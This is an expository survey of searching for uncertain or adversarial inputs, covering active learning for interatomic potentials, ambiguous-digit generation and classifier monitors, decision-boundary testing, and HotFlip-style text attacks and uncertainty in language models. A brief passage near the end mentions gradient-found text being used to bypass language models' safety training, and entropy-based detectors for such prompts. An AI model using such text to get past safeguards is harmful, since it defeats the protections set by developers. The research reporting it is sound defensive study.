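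Every query also needs a new calculation, because moving an atom even slightly changes the true energy. In adversarial training of image classifiers, by contrast, an altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat".

### The attack on force variance

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, construct queries by gradient ascent on the positions of the atoms:

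1. Train five networks on the labelled geometries, with different random splits of the data.
2. Take a known geometry and shift each atom by a very small random amount.
3. Compute the gradient of a score with respect to the atoms' positions, and move the atoms to raise the score. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
4. Calculate the true energy and forces of the resulting geometry, usually with DFT.
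5. Add the result to the training data, retrain the five networks and start again.

The score multiplies the networks' disagreement by a weight that favours low energies:

score = (1/Q) · exp(−E/kT) · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the five networks' force predictions, averaged over all atoms and directions, and E is the networks' average predicted energy. Q is a constant that keeps the numbers in a convenient range and doesn't affect which geometry scores highest. The table leaves out Q and uses kT = 20 kcal/mol, the value used in the experiments on molecules.

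| | Energy | Force variance | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate distortion | 10 | 4 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Severe distortion | 60 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The severe distortion has five times the variance but a lower score. Each extra 20 kcal/mol multiplies the weight by 0.37, so it raises the score only if it makes the variance more than 2.7 times as large.

A kT of 20 kcal/mol corresponds to a temperature of about 10,000 K, far above any temperature in the simulations. With the room-temperature value of kT, an energy of 10 kcal/mol would have a weight of less than one ten-millionth, and the search would hardly leave the known geometry. The weight is therefore better understood as a soft limit on energy than as a realistic probability.

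The weight also depends on the networks' own energy predictions, which are least reliable where the networks are most uncertain. In a one-dimensional test, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues found that some retrained ensembles predicted negative energies far from the data, where the true energy was high. The score could then rise without limit, and only the fixed number of steps stopped the search. In such cases, the search returns an input that is not even a local maximum of the score.

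Cezar and colleagues trace this kind of attack to earlier work by Cubuk and Schoenholz, who raised the uncertainty of the energy rather than of the forces. In the one-dimensional test, force variance separated familiar from unfamiliar positions better than energy variance did. Most unfamiliar positions had a force variance above the 70th percentile for the training positions, while the energy variance of some was as low as the 20th percentile. But at the top of the barrier between two energy minima, force variance fell even though there was no training data nearby, because the networks all predicted zero force there.

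### A landscape with two wells

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues first compared the attack with random sampling on an artificial energy landscape:

E(x, y) = 10x⁴ − 10x² + 2x + 4y²

The energy landscape has a deep well near x = −0.75, with an energy of −3.96, and a shallow one near x = 0.65, with an energy of −1.14. The initial training points all had energies below −2, so they came only from the deep well, and the first ensemble predicted only one well. Over several rounds, the attacks moved out of the deep well and reached the shallow one.

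The random method shifted known points by up to 1.0 in each coordinate. Smaller shifts often failed to leave the first well. In more than 100 repetitions, random sampling collected more points, but its median final error was two to three times higher. The median energy of its points was also ten times higher, because many landed on the steep outer slopes.

Both methods discarded near-duplicates and points with low uncertainty, but only the attack used the energy weight. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from avoiding high energies rather than from following gradients. Ranking many random points by the same score would have separated the two effects.

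### Ammonia

An ammonia molecule is a low pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. It can turn inside out when the nitrogen passes through the plane of the hydrogens. The energy barrier to this inversion is a good test because the training data contained no examples chosen to show it.

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues started with 78 geometries, made by displacing the atoms along the molecule's natural vibrations. In each generation, they ran 30 attacks of 60 steps each, starting from the molecule's lowest-energy shape, and labelled the 30 resulting geometries with DFT. They therefore trained the first ensemble on 78 geometries, the second on 108 and the third on 138.

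The first ensemble underestimated the inversion barrier by about 1 kcal/mol. The second was within 0.25 kcal/mol of the DFT value. An ensemble trained on random distortions overestimated the barrier, and its predictions were more uncertain even for shapes close to the stable one.

They then ran 100 short simulations with each ensemble at each of six temperatures, from 500 to 1,000 K. A simulation counted as unstable if hydrogen atoms came too close together or moved too far apart, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the most stable shape. None of the first ensemble's simulations were stable, compared with 83% of the third's and 63% of those from the ensemble trained on random distortions.

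With 600 simulations per ensemble, chance variation between simulations can't explain a gap of 20 points. But the comparison was biased in favour of the attack. The ensemble trained on random distortions apparently didn't have the 78 vibrational geometries. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues think this explains its larger errors at low energies. They list sets of 30 and 100 random geometries, both smaller than the third ensemble's training set. The attacks clearly helped, since the 78 geometries alone gave no stable simulations. A fairer test would have added 60 random distortions to the same 78 geometries.

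At high energies, the ensemble trained on random distortions was slightly more accurate than the one trained on attacks, because its training data included more high-energy geometries. The developers accepted this drawback; ordinary simulations don't reach those energies.

### Flexible molecules and zeolites

Moving atoms individually works less well when a molecule changes shape by rotating around its bonds, because many atoms have to move together. Alanine dipeptide, a small flexible molecule, has two important rotation angles. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues applied the adversarial attack directly to these angles by computing the gradient through the geometry of the rotation.

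The starting data were 10,000 snapshots from simulations with a conventional force field, a simpler potential with a fixed formula, which also provided the labels. After seven generations of networks, with 50 attacks on the angles per generation, simulations stayed stable for longer. Three rounds of attacks on individual atoms increased the training data by about 20% but didn't make the networks more robust. Combining the two kinds of attack gave much longer simulations. The method therefore depended on a chemist knowing in advance which movements mattered.

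Some rotations pushed parts of the molecule into each other. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded shapes with extremely high energies, such as those above 200 kcal/mol, because including them interfered with training. The networks' predictions for such shapes therefore remained uncertain, and simulations that started from them were unstable. The paper leaves open whether one network can predict both stable shapes and such extreme ones with similar accuracy.

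The largest test involved zeolites, porous minerals, with organic molecules inside their pores. The initial networks had more than 17,000 DFT calculations to learn from, yet 23% of simulations with a single network were unstable. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues then compared two ways of adding data:

| Data added | New DFT calculations | Unstable simulations after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from ordinary simulations | 4,879 | 8% |
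| Attacks on force variance | 543 | 3% |

The attacks used a ninth as many new calculations as the simulation-based method. However, the retrained model in the first row was a single network, while the one in the second was an ensemble of five. Averaging five networks had already reduced the initial failure rate from 23% to 20%, so it may explain part of the five-point difference. *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) reports a similar effect on alanine dipeptide and attributes the better results of ensembles to their greater robustness rather than to a better search. Even if the attacks only matched the simulation-based method, they would save most of the new calculations.

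### Biasing a simulation towards uncertainty

Gradient ascent takes atoms straight to an uncertain geometry. Two groups working independently instead kept the simulation and added a force that pushes it towards uncertainty. Van der Oord and colleagues call their version hyperactive learning. It replaces the energy E with

E − τσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the energy predictions and τ sets the strength of the bias. Uncertain configurations then have a lower effective energy, so the simulation drifts towards them. When the relative disagreement about any atom's force gets too large, the program stops, labels the configuration and retrains the model.

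In a test on short chains of polyethylene glycol, a bias force about 20% as strong as the ordinary forces produced a stable potential with roughly a tenth of the exploratory simulation steps that unbiased runs needed. But the biased and unbiased runs all needed about 80 rounds of labelling, so the bias saved simulation time but not DFT calculations. At 25%, the model was unstable because the simulation had collected many unphysical, high-energy configurations. These are the closest equivalent here to the meaningless characters of 1992, except that their labels were correct and training on them made the model worse.

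With slightly longer chains, the biased simulation found configurations in which the two ends of the molecule formed hydrogen bonds. A model trained on ordinary simulations at 500 K had an energy error of 49 meV on similar test data but 311 meV on these configurations. Adding simulations at 800 K to the training data didn't reduce the larger error. Many of the configurations had low energies, so they were physically plausible. Training on the configurations reduced the error on them to 48 meV, but this is training error. For an alloy of aluminium and silicon, 88 configurations of 32 atoms were enough to predict the melting temperature accurately.

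Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, put a limit on the bias:

E_bias = −A · (1 − exp(−ρ²/2B²))

Here ρ is the ensemble's disagreement about the energy, adjusted for the number of atoms. The bias lowers the energy by 39% of A when ρ equals B, and by 99% when ρ is three times B. Beyond that, extra uncertainty hardly lowers the energy further, so the bias does little to push the simulation toward absurd configurations. The user has to choose A and B for each problem, which the paper calls the method's major limitation.

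Kulichenko and colleagues tested the method on glycine, the smallest amino acid. Each sampling method added 1,280 structures to the same set of 125. The table shows how many structures in each final training set were in a high-energy region that ordinary simulations rarely reach.

| Sampling method | Structures in the high-energy region |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation, 350 K | 105 |
| Biased simulation, 350 K | 289 |
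| Ordinary simulation, 600 K | 290 |
| Ordinary simulation, 1,000 K | 394 |

Simulations at 600 K reached the region about as often as biased simulations did, but took more steps. Simulations at 1,000 K were fast but sampled the low-energy shapes too rarely. The model trained on data from biased sampling was the most accurate on test structures from other sampling methods.

However, the model trained on ordinary 350 K data had the lowest error, by about 0.11 kcal/mol, on 50,000 structures from an ordinary simulation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses the term active-learning bias for the general problem that the selected examples do not represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Searching for uncertain inputs can therefore make a model more reliable in rare situations but slightly less accurate in common ones.

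### Whether disagreement predicts error

Searching for inputs where the networks disagree is worthwhile only if the networks are wrong there. Variance measures how far their predictions are from each other, not from the true value. If three networks predict forces of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, their standard deviation is 0.1. If the true force is 1.5, their typical error is about 0.5, but a search for high variance will miss this geometry.

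Uncertainty can also be high where the prediction is correct, and labelling such a point wastes a calculation. In their one-dimensional test, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues found that high variance often accompanied high error but did not guarantee it, because the networks could sometimes interpolate correctly between distant training points.

On ordinary test data, uncertainty estimates correlate moderately well with actual errors. *AdaptNTK* (2026) describes a single-network measure of uncertainty based on how far a configuration lies from the training data in the network's internal features. Its rank correlation with actual force errors was 0.68, the highest of the methods compared. But a search for uncertain inputs ends at unusual configurations, where such a correlation may not hold.

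Cezar and colleagues measured the errors at those endpoints. They trained 20 networks on liquid water, using an existing potential in place of quantum calculations so that the correct forces were cheap to compute. They then calibrated the ensemble's standard deviation σ against real errors with the formula

calibrated uncertainty = a · σᵇ

where a and b are fitted numbers. Instead of maximising uncertainty, their search moves the atoms until the calibrated uncertainty reaches a chosen target.

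Without calibration, the actual errors were about twice the target. Calibration brought the average error close to the target up to about 200 meV/Å (a unit of force), but beyond that the error was higher. The networks were more wrong than their disagreement suggested, which is the opposite of a false alarm. The calibration is least reliable at the high uncertainties that an unrestricted search looks for, because few training examples have large errors.

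Searching for the most uncertain input is therefore not always the best way to find training data. Cezar and colleagues aim for moderate errors, large enough for the network to learn from but small enough for the calibration to remain reliable. A few networks were enough to run the search, but reliable calibration required about ten.

They used this method to learn the behaviour of water from a single starting structure. Allegro, a recent type of network that builds in rotational symmetry, became fully stable after about 80 training structures. DeePMD, an older type, needed about 220 with a target of 200 meV/Å and about 350 with a target of 100 meV/Å, so the higher, more ambitious target worked better for it. In an earlier study, 10,000 structures gave simulations that stayed stable for about a quarter of a nanosecond on average, compared with two nanoseconds here, but that study used a different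 model of water and different simulation conditions.

In large systems, developers also need to know where the error is, because DFT can't label the whole simulation. *Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution* (2024) started with the attack on force variance, using three networks. Once the potential could run simulations of bulk material, the researchers calculated how much each atom contributed to the uncertainty. However, *Spatially Resolved Uncertainties for Machine Learning Potentials* (2024) found that uncertainties correlated with actual error for small regions but not for individual atoms.

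### Large pretrained potentials

It is easy to show an improvement on ammonia and glycine because the first networks had learned almost nothing. Many chemists can now start from a foundation model, a large potential trained on many kinds of material. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Data Sets for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that these models perform inconsistently away from stable structures. The likely reason is that much of their training data shows atoms settling into stable positions. There should therefore still be inputs worth labelling for these models.

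Two experiments on pretrained ANI potentials support this. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues found configurations at accessible energies where the potentials were uncertain for methane, ammonia and water, all of which were in the training data, and especially for alanine dipeptide, which was not. Kulichenko and colleagues used the pretrained ANI-1x, whose training data did not include bond-breaking reactions, to simulate acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, an ordinary simulation produced no jumps and a biased one produced 90. Heating the molecule to 620 K produced 48 jumps but distorted its other bonds more.

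Neither experiment retrained the potential on the inputs the search found. The experiments show that the search can still find gaps in what a pretrained model has learned, but not how much the model would improve by training on those inputs. ANI-1x is also specialised for organic molecules, so the results may not carry over to foundation models that cover many more elements and materials.

For large models, a shallow ensemble reduces the computation needed to measure disagreement by sharing every layer except the last, although members that share most of their weights may also make the same mistakes. *AdaptNTK* uses only one network and ran each round of active learning 2.6 times faster than a three-network ensemble. It also updates its uncertainty estimates after each selection, without the new label or retraining, so it is less likely to select several nearly identical inputs in one batch.

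## Handwritten digits that are ambiguous to people as well

Some images of handwritten digits have no single correct label. A character halfway between a 4 and a 9 could be either, and more training data would not change that. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. True ambiguity depends only on the image and the task, while the entropy of a network's prediction also depends on how well the network has learned the task.

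Runtime monitors, programs that flag when a classifier shouldn't be trusted, need to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar or invalid ones because each calls for a different response. If an ultrasound scan contains too little information to be classified clearly, a system that looks for cancer should report probabilities so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the scan shows an implant unlike anything in the training data, a doctor should label it, and the label can help to retrain the network. If the picture isn't a scan at all, the system should give no prediction. A developer who tests the monitor only on unfamiliar or attacked images won't know whether it detects ambiguous ones.

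### Why searching one network rarely works

Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images, out of 10,000, on which a standard classifier had the highest predictive entropy. They judged only 18 of these to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others weren't recognisable digits, and some were clear digits that were difficult for the classifier.

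Another problem with gradient ascent on entropy is that its objective doesn't reward an image for looking like two digits. If the search starts from a clear 4, the network's decision boundary is usually only a few faint pixel changes away, so the result still looks like a 4. If it starts from noise, it can reach a tie between classes with an image that doesn't look like any digit. To find an image that is ambiguous to people as well, the search has to stay among images that look like digits, and the network's boundary has to lie among those that people are unsure about.

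### Generating ambiguous digits

Weiss and colleagues' generator, AmbiGuess, doesn't use the classifier under test. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from the code. A code halfway between those of two digits often produces an intermediate shape. But if an autoencoder has learned all ten digits, the line from 0 to 7 may pass through the codes for 4 and produce clear 4s. AmbiGuess therefore handles two classes at a time:

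1. Train an autoencoder on two digits, with codes of two numbers each. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these codes from points drawn from two chosen clusters, and the encoder learns to fool it. This moves the codes for one digit towards, say, (−3, 0) and those for the other towards (3, 0).
2. Divide the area between the clusters into a grid. Use the discriminator to estimate the two class probabilities at the centre of each cell, and discard cells where they differ too much.
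3. Choose among the remaining cells at random, favouring those where a small change in the code changes the image most. This makes the images more varied.
4. Turn a random point in the chosen cell into an image and label it with its own two probabilities. Keep it if they are close enough.

If the clusters are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, their centres are 6 units apart, and the discriminator has learned them exactly, a point midway between the centres gets a label of 50% for each digit. Half a unit from there towards either centre, the label is already 95% to 5%. For test images, Weiss and colleagues allowed the two probabilities to differ by at most 0.25, which in this example limits the images to a strip only 0.17 units wide.

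The ambiguous datasets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each contain 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The table gives average results for four network designs on digits. Each ambiguous image's label gives probabilities for two classes, and the more probable class counts as correct.

| Training images | Test images | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top two | Top two are the intended pair | Entropy |
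|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ambiguous | Ambiguous | 53% | 98% | 95% | 1.22 |
| Ordinary only | Ambiguous | 42% | 64% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary only | Ordinary | 97% | 99% | – | 0.10 |

The 95% result shows that networks can learn which two digits an image is meant to combine, but these networks had trained on thousands of images from the same generator. Networks trained only on ordinary digits ranked the intended pair highest for 32% of the images, which were unfamiliar to them as well as ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues added ambiguous images to the training data to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of unfamiliarity.

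The only human check was the researchers' own review of 300 random images from each test set. They judged only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid. One was a plain 0 with a barely visible line inside it, which had apparently raised the discriminator's probability for a 1. Many of the clothing images were two items laid over each other, because most pairs of garments have no realistic intermediate. Weiss and colleagues leave a full human experiment to future work, so a label of 60% to 40% is only the discriminator's estimate, and people might split differently between the two classes.

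### What sixteen monitors caught

Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 monitors on four kinds of problem image: ambiguous images, adversarial examples from four attacks, corrupted images, and invalid images (clothing shown to digit classifiers and digits shown to clothing classifiers). The table shows the chance that a monitor rates a random problem image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one; guessing would score 0.5. Each cell lists the MNIST figure first, then Fashion-MNIST.

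| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.97 / 0.89 | – | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | – | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

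MDSA measures how far the network's internal activations lie from those of training images in the predicted class. The autoencoder monitor flags images it rebuilds badly. Both are much better than entropy at detecting adversarial examples, and much worse at detecting ambiguity. The autoencoder trained on digits detected clothing almost perfectly, but the one trained on clothing missed simple digits, apparently because it could rebuild them well enough. Catching all four kinds of image therefore requires more than one monitor.

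MDSA scored 0.31 and 0.32, whereas a monitor that couldn't detect ambiguity at all would score about 0.5. It rated the ambiguous images as more typical than ordinary ones, perhaps because the training set contained so many from the same generator. Weiss and colleagues take the scores as confirmation that MDSA detects only unfamiliar inputs, but that wouldn't explain scores below 0.5. MDSA might score quite differently on a network trained only on ordinary images, which is the more usual situation.

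The adversarial scores are probably too favourable, because the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the monitor. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could make the network almost certain of the wrong class, which would defeat any monitor based on the network's output probabilities.

### Testing the decision boundary

If a classifier's decision boundary runs through clear digits, the classifier gets some of them wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, look for places where this happens with a tool called DeepJanus. It converts a digit into smooth curves and uses an evolutionary algorithm to move the curves' control points, to find pairs of very similar digits where one is classified correctly and the other incorrectly. The tool also favours pairs unlike those it has already found,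 so that they cover more of the boundary.

Twenty people recruited online judged the results, and found fewer valid digits on the boundary of a well-trained classifier than on that of a poorly trained one. Riccio and Tonella found the same pattern in a simulated lane-keeping system. When well trained, it failed almost only on roads that break American highway design guidelines. Boundary images therefore become harder for people as the classifier improves, but many of them are invalid rather than ambiguous. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) later compared people's judgements of validity with automated checks, and examined whether generated images keep their original label.

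Drawing digits as curves is easy, but photographs have no such simple description. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use StyleGAN, an image generator whose code has separate layers for shape, texture and colour. Their tool, Mimicry, starts with a generated image and finds the classifier's second most likely class. It then blends the image's code w₀ with the code w₁ of an image from that class:

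new code = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w₁

Each layer has its own κ, so a car can take on the shape of a truck but keep its own colour. An optimiser adjusts these values until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probability. Mimicry, like the label-based boundary search used by outside attackers, needs no access to the classifier's weights, but it also uses the output probabilities and a generator trained on the classifier's data, which helps to keep the images realistic. Weißl and colleagues report that it got closer to the boundary than two older tools, DeepJanus and Sinvad, and that people judged more of its images valid.

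Other methods search for images that a classifier gets wrong, rather than images it scores as a tie between classes. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) searched the codes of three kinds of generator for such images and had 364 people check the results. If an image intended as a 9 is misclassified, this counts as the classifier's error only if people still see a 9. If the image now looks like a 4, the classifier may be right. Simple generators related to autoencoders were good enough for MNIST. On complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their intended label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adapts a diffusion model's guidance to each test image and found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators.

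### Images on which two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for images that two models classify differently. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

The models give each digit its own probability, and the probabilities don't have to sum to one. If model A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and model B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7, the score is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Their search starts from noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score.

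The search for an image that two models classify differently doesn't need a correct label, because at least one of the models must be wrong. Thirty people then rated 720 such images, made for nine MNIST models, along with 100 ordinary digits. When both models were standard classifiers, the images were usually meaningless to people, like the fooling images evolved for a single network, so the human judgments disagreed with both models.

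When one of the two models was generative, meaning it had learned what each digit looks like, the resulting image was usually a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's classification. A generative model with a separate autoencoder for each digit predicted people's ratings best overall, but the standard classifiers did better on ordinary digits alone, so the ranking depends heavily on the images used. On CIFAR-10, with 60 people and seven models, the best model was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution, followed by two adversarially trained networks. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average rating of the other people did.

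A controversial image is one that models confidently classify differently, even though people may all see a clear 7. Mutual information is also high for such images. Developers can use them to compare two classifiers that have similar accuracy. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) searched an image generator for disagreements between eight pairs of models and found four times as many as an earlier tool did within the same testing budget.

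### Asking people what they see

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested directly whether images on a network's boundary are ambiguous to people. They used a diffusion model trained on MNIST and corrected the image at each denoising step:

next image = denoised image − γ · (gradient of L)

Here γ sets the strength of the correction. In one version, L is the cross-entropy between a classifier's output and a target that gives two chosen digits a probability of one half each. In the other, L pushes the outputs of two classifiers towards different digits. The diffusion model keeps the image looking like handwriting while the gradient moves it towards the decision boundary. Without the diffusion model, the images were often unrecognisable and people's answers were nearly random. Wei and colleagues also filtered the images with a network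 trained to predict whether people would call an image a digit.

Excluding the 154 of 400 participants who failed attention checks left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of its answers named either of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10%. The success rate was over 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. This definition is lenient because each image got only about six answers on average. If five people chose one intended digit, a single answer for the other was enough for a success, even if that person pressed the wrong key.

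A single network's uncertainty can also be a poor predictor of how ambiguous an image is to people. The rank correlation between the entropy of one classifier's predictions and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back from training. The first figure might be higher on unselected images, because the search had pushed many of the probabilities close to one half or one. Even so, the improvement suggests that a search for ambiguous images should use a network trained on the range of human answers rather than on one label per image.

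Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a network for each of 18 people and generated images intended to make two people give different answers. The success rate rose by about 3 percentage points. Among the images on which the two people split between the intended digits, the share on which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the approach to facial expressions.

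The spread of people's answers has the same limitation as the predictive entropy of an ensemble. An even split could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain the digit was a 4 and half were certain it was a 9. People tended to take longer to answer when the image was more divisive (rank correlation 0.55), which suggests that at least some of them were hesitating.

### One test image for faulty hardware

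An optimised image can also test the chip that runs a network. Memristive chips store the network's weights as electrical resistances and do the multiplication inside the memory, which saves energy. But some memory cells get stuck or change state, and resistance varies between devices and with temperature. These faults alter the weights and can lower accuracy.

In *Few-Shot Testing*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) search for an image that gives nearly equal logits on the fault-free network, then measure how far the logits spread apart on the chip. Equal logits give every class the same probability, so such an image is a maximally uncertain input for a classifier. They call this minimum uncertainty, however, because they measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the logits.

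Starting with equal logits makes small faults easier to detect. Suppose faults add independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logits. If the logits started equal, their standard deviation rises from 0 to about 0.1. If they started with a standard deviation of 3, as they might for an ordinary image, it rises only to about √(3² + 0.1²), or 3.002.

The search gives each pixel a bell-shaped distribution instead of a fixed value. It adjusts the means and spreads of these distributions to minimise

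standard deviation of the logits + α · KL(pixel distributions ‖ prior)

The second term keeps the distributions close to the prior, a simple starting assumption. The developer can then draw one image from these distributions and store it on the chip. To run a check, the chip classifies the image and compares the standard deviation of the logits with a threshold slightly above the fault-free value. If the standard deviation exceeds the threshold, the network needs recalibration or retraining. Networks with only one or two outputs need several images, because so few logits give a poor estimate of the spread.

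Ahmed and Tahoori simulated faults in networks for classification, image segmentation and image generation, with 1,000 runs for each type and severity of fault. The test caught between 96.8% and 100% of faulty networks when faults could affect the whole network, but as few as 88.8% when faults affected only 10% of the layers. The test also missed up to 5% of faults that reduced accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

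Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. For one large ImageNet network, a threshold 0.040 above the fault-free value caught every faulty copy, one 0.052 above caught half, and one 0.054 above caught 6%. A lower threshold catches more faults but leaves less room for harmless electrical noise in a working chip. Coverage counts only faulty networks, so 100% coverage does not rule out false alarms. The faults were simulated, and real chips may fail in ways the simulation leaves out.

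## Language models under altered text

Attacks on image classifiers can change pixel values by tiny amounts, but an attacker altering text has to replace whole words or characters. The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of its effect. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" alters one word but reverses the meaning, so a sentiment classifier should change its answer. The attacker can still use the gradient, but only to estimate which replacements are worth trying.

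### Scoring a replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character or word as a list with a 1 for the symbol that is present and a 0 for every other symbol in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives a slope for every symbol, including the absent ones. Replacing a with b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

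score(a → b) = slope of b − slope of a

Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a weight for each word in a review and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The review "a good name for a dull film" has a total of −1, so the classifier correctly predicts "negative", with a loss of 0.31. The slope of the loss for each word is the word's weight times 0.27, the probability of the wrong class. The word "good" has a weight of 1, so its slope is 0.27.

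| Replacement for "good" | Weight | Slope | Score | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −2 | −0.54 | −0.81 | −0.30 |
| decent | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| terrific | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| triumph | 3 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The scores rank the words correctly but get the size of their effects wrong, because replacing a whole word is too large a step for a linear estimate. For "bad", the score predicts that the loss will fall by 0.81, but the loss is only 0.31 to begin with. In a deep network, a word's effect also depends on its neighbours, so even the ranking can be wrong. "Triumph" has the highest score but isn't an adjective, so requiring the replacement to be the same part of speech rules it out. That leaves "terrific", which raises the total to 0.5, so the classifier labels the review positive.

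Trying every single-character change to a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 runs of the network, but the estimate scores them all with one forward and one backward pass. To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and recomputes the gradient for each.

### Results on small classifiers

The main target was a 2017 network that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article changed the prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. As with the panda photograph, the alteration made the network both wrong and more confident.

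The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. People's median accuracy in classifying the articles fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% after the changes. Adversarial training on character changes reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The training attack was weaker than the test attack because it made all its changes after a single gradient computation.

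Whole words were much harder to change without altering the meaning. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar vector representation, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had classified correctly. In one example, replacing "good" with "terrific" caused the classifier to mislabel a very negative review.

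Without such rules, the search tends to produce nonsense. In an example from *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025), a gradient-guided search replaced the opening of a children's story with an unreadable string of word fragments. The language model assigned the story's next sentence a loss of 18.64 after the real opening and 13.47 after the string. Researchers have also used text found by gradient-guided search to bypass the safety training of language models.

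Developers can use the same score to generate training data. *OutFlip* (2021) applies it to whole words to create sentences outside a classifier's existing categories, so that the classifier can learn to recognise unfamiliar requests.

### Three measures of uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is the most direct measure of the model's uncertainty, but it combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", the first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, although both answers name the same city.

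Entropy can also drift as generated text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which the entropy per token matched the model's actual loss at first, then rose above it. The likely cause is that small errors accumulate, because the model generates each token from its own earlier output.

Another measure is disagreement among sampled answers. The user asks the same question several times, takes the most common answer, and counts how often it occurred. If eight of ten answers are B, the confidence is 80%. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the user needs a way to decide when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

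The user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "B, 80%". This number is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) compared the two on yes-or-no questions. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged about 43%, while the confidence computed from its token probabilities averaged 92%. With only two options, a confidence below 50% in the chosen answer makes no sense as a probability.

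### Text that raises entropy

Unusual text tends to raise a model's entropy, even without a search for inputs that do so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the relative change in entropy was roughly proportional to how much more surprising an incoming token was than the model had expected. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) takes a baseline for next-token entropy from the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) and flags a user's message if the entropy departs from that baseline for long enough.

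Like Bayesian image classifiers, such a detector can flag unusual inputs that aren't attacks. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, found that combining entropy with other uncertainty measures and geometric features worked better than any of them alone.

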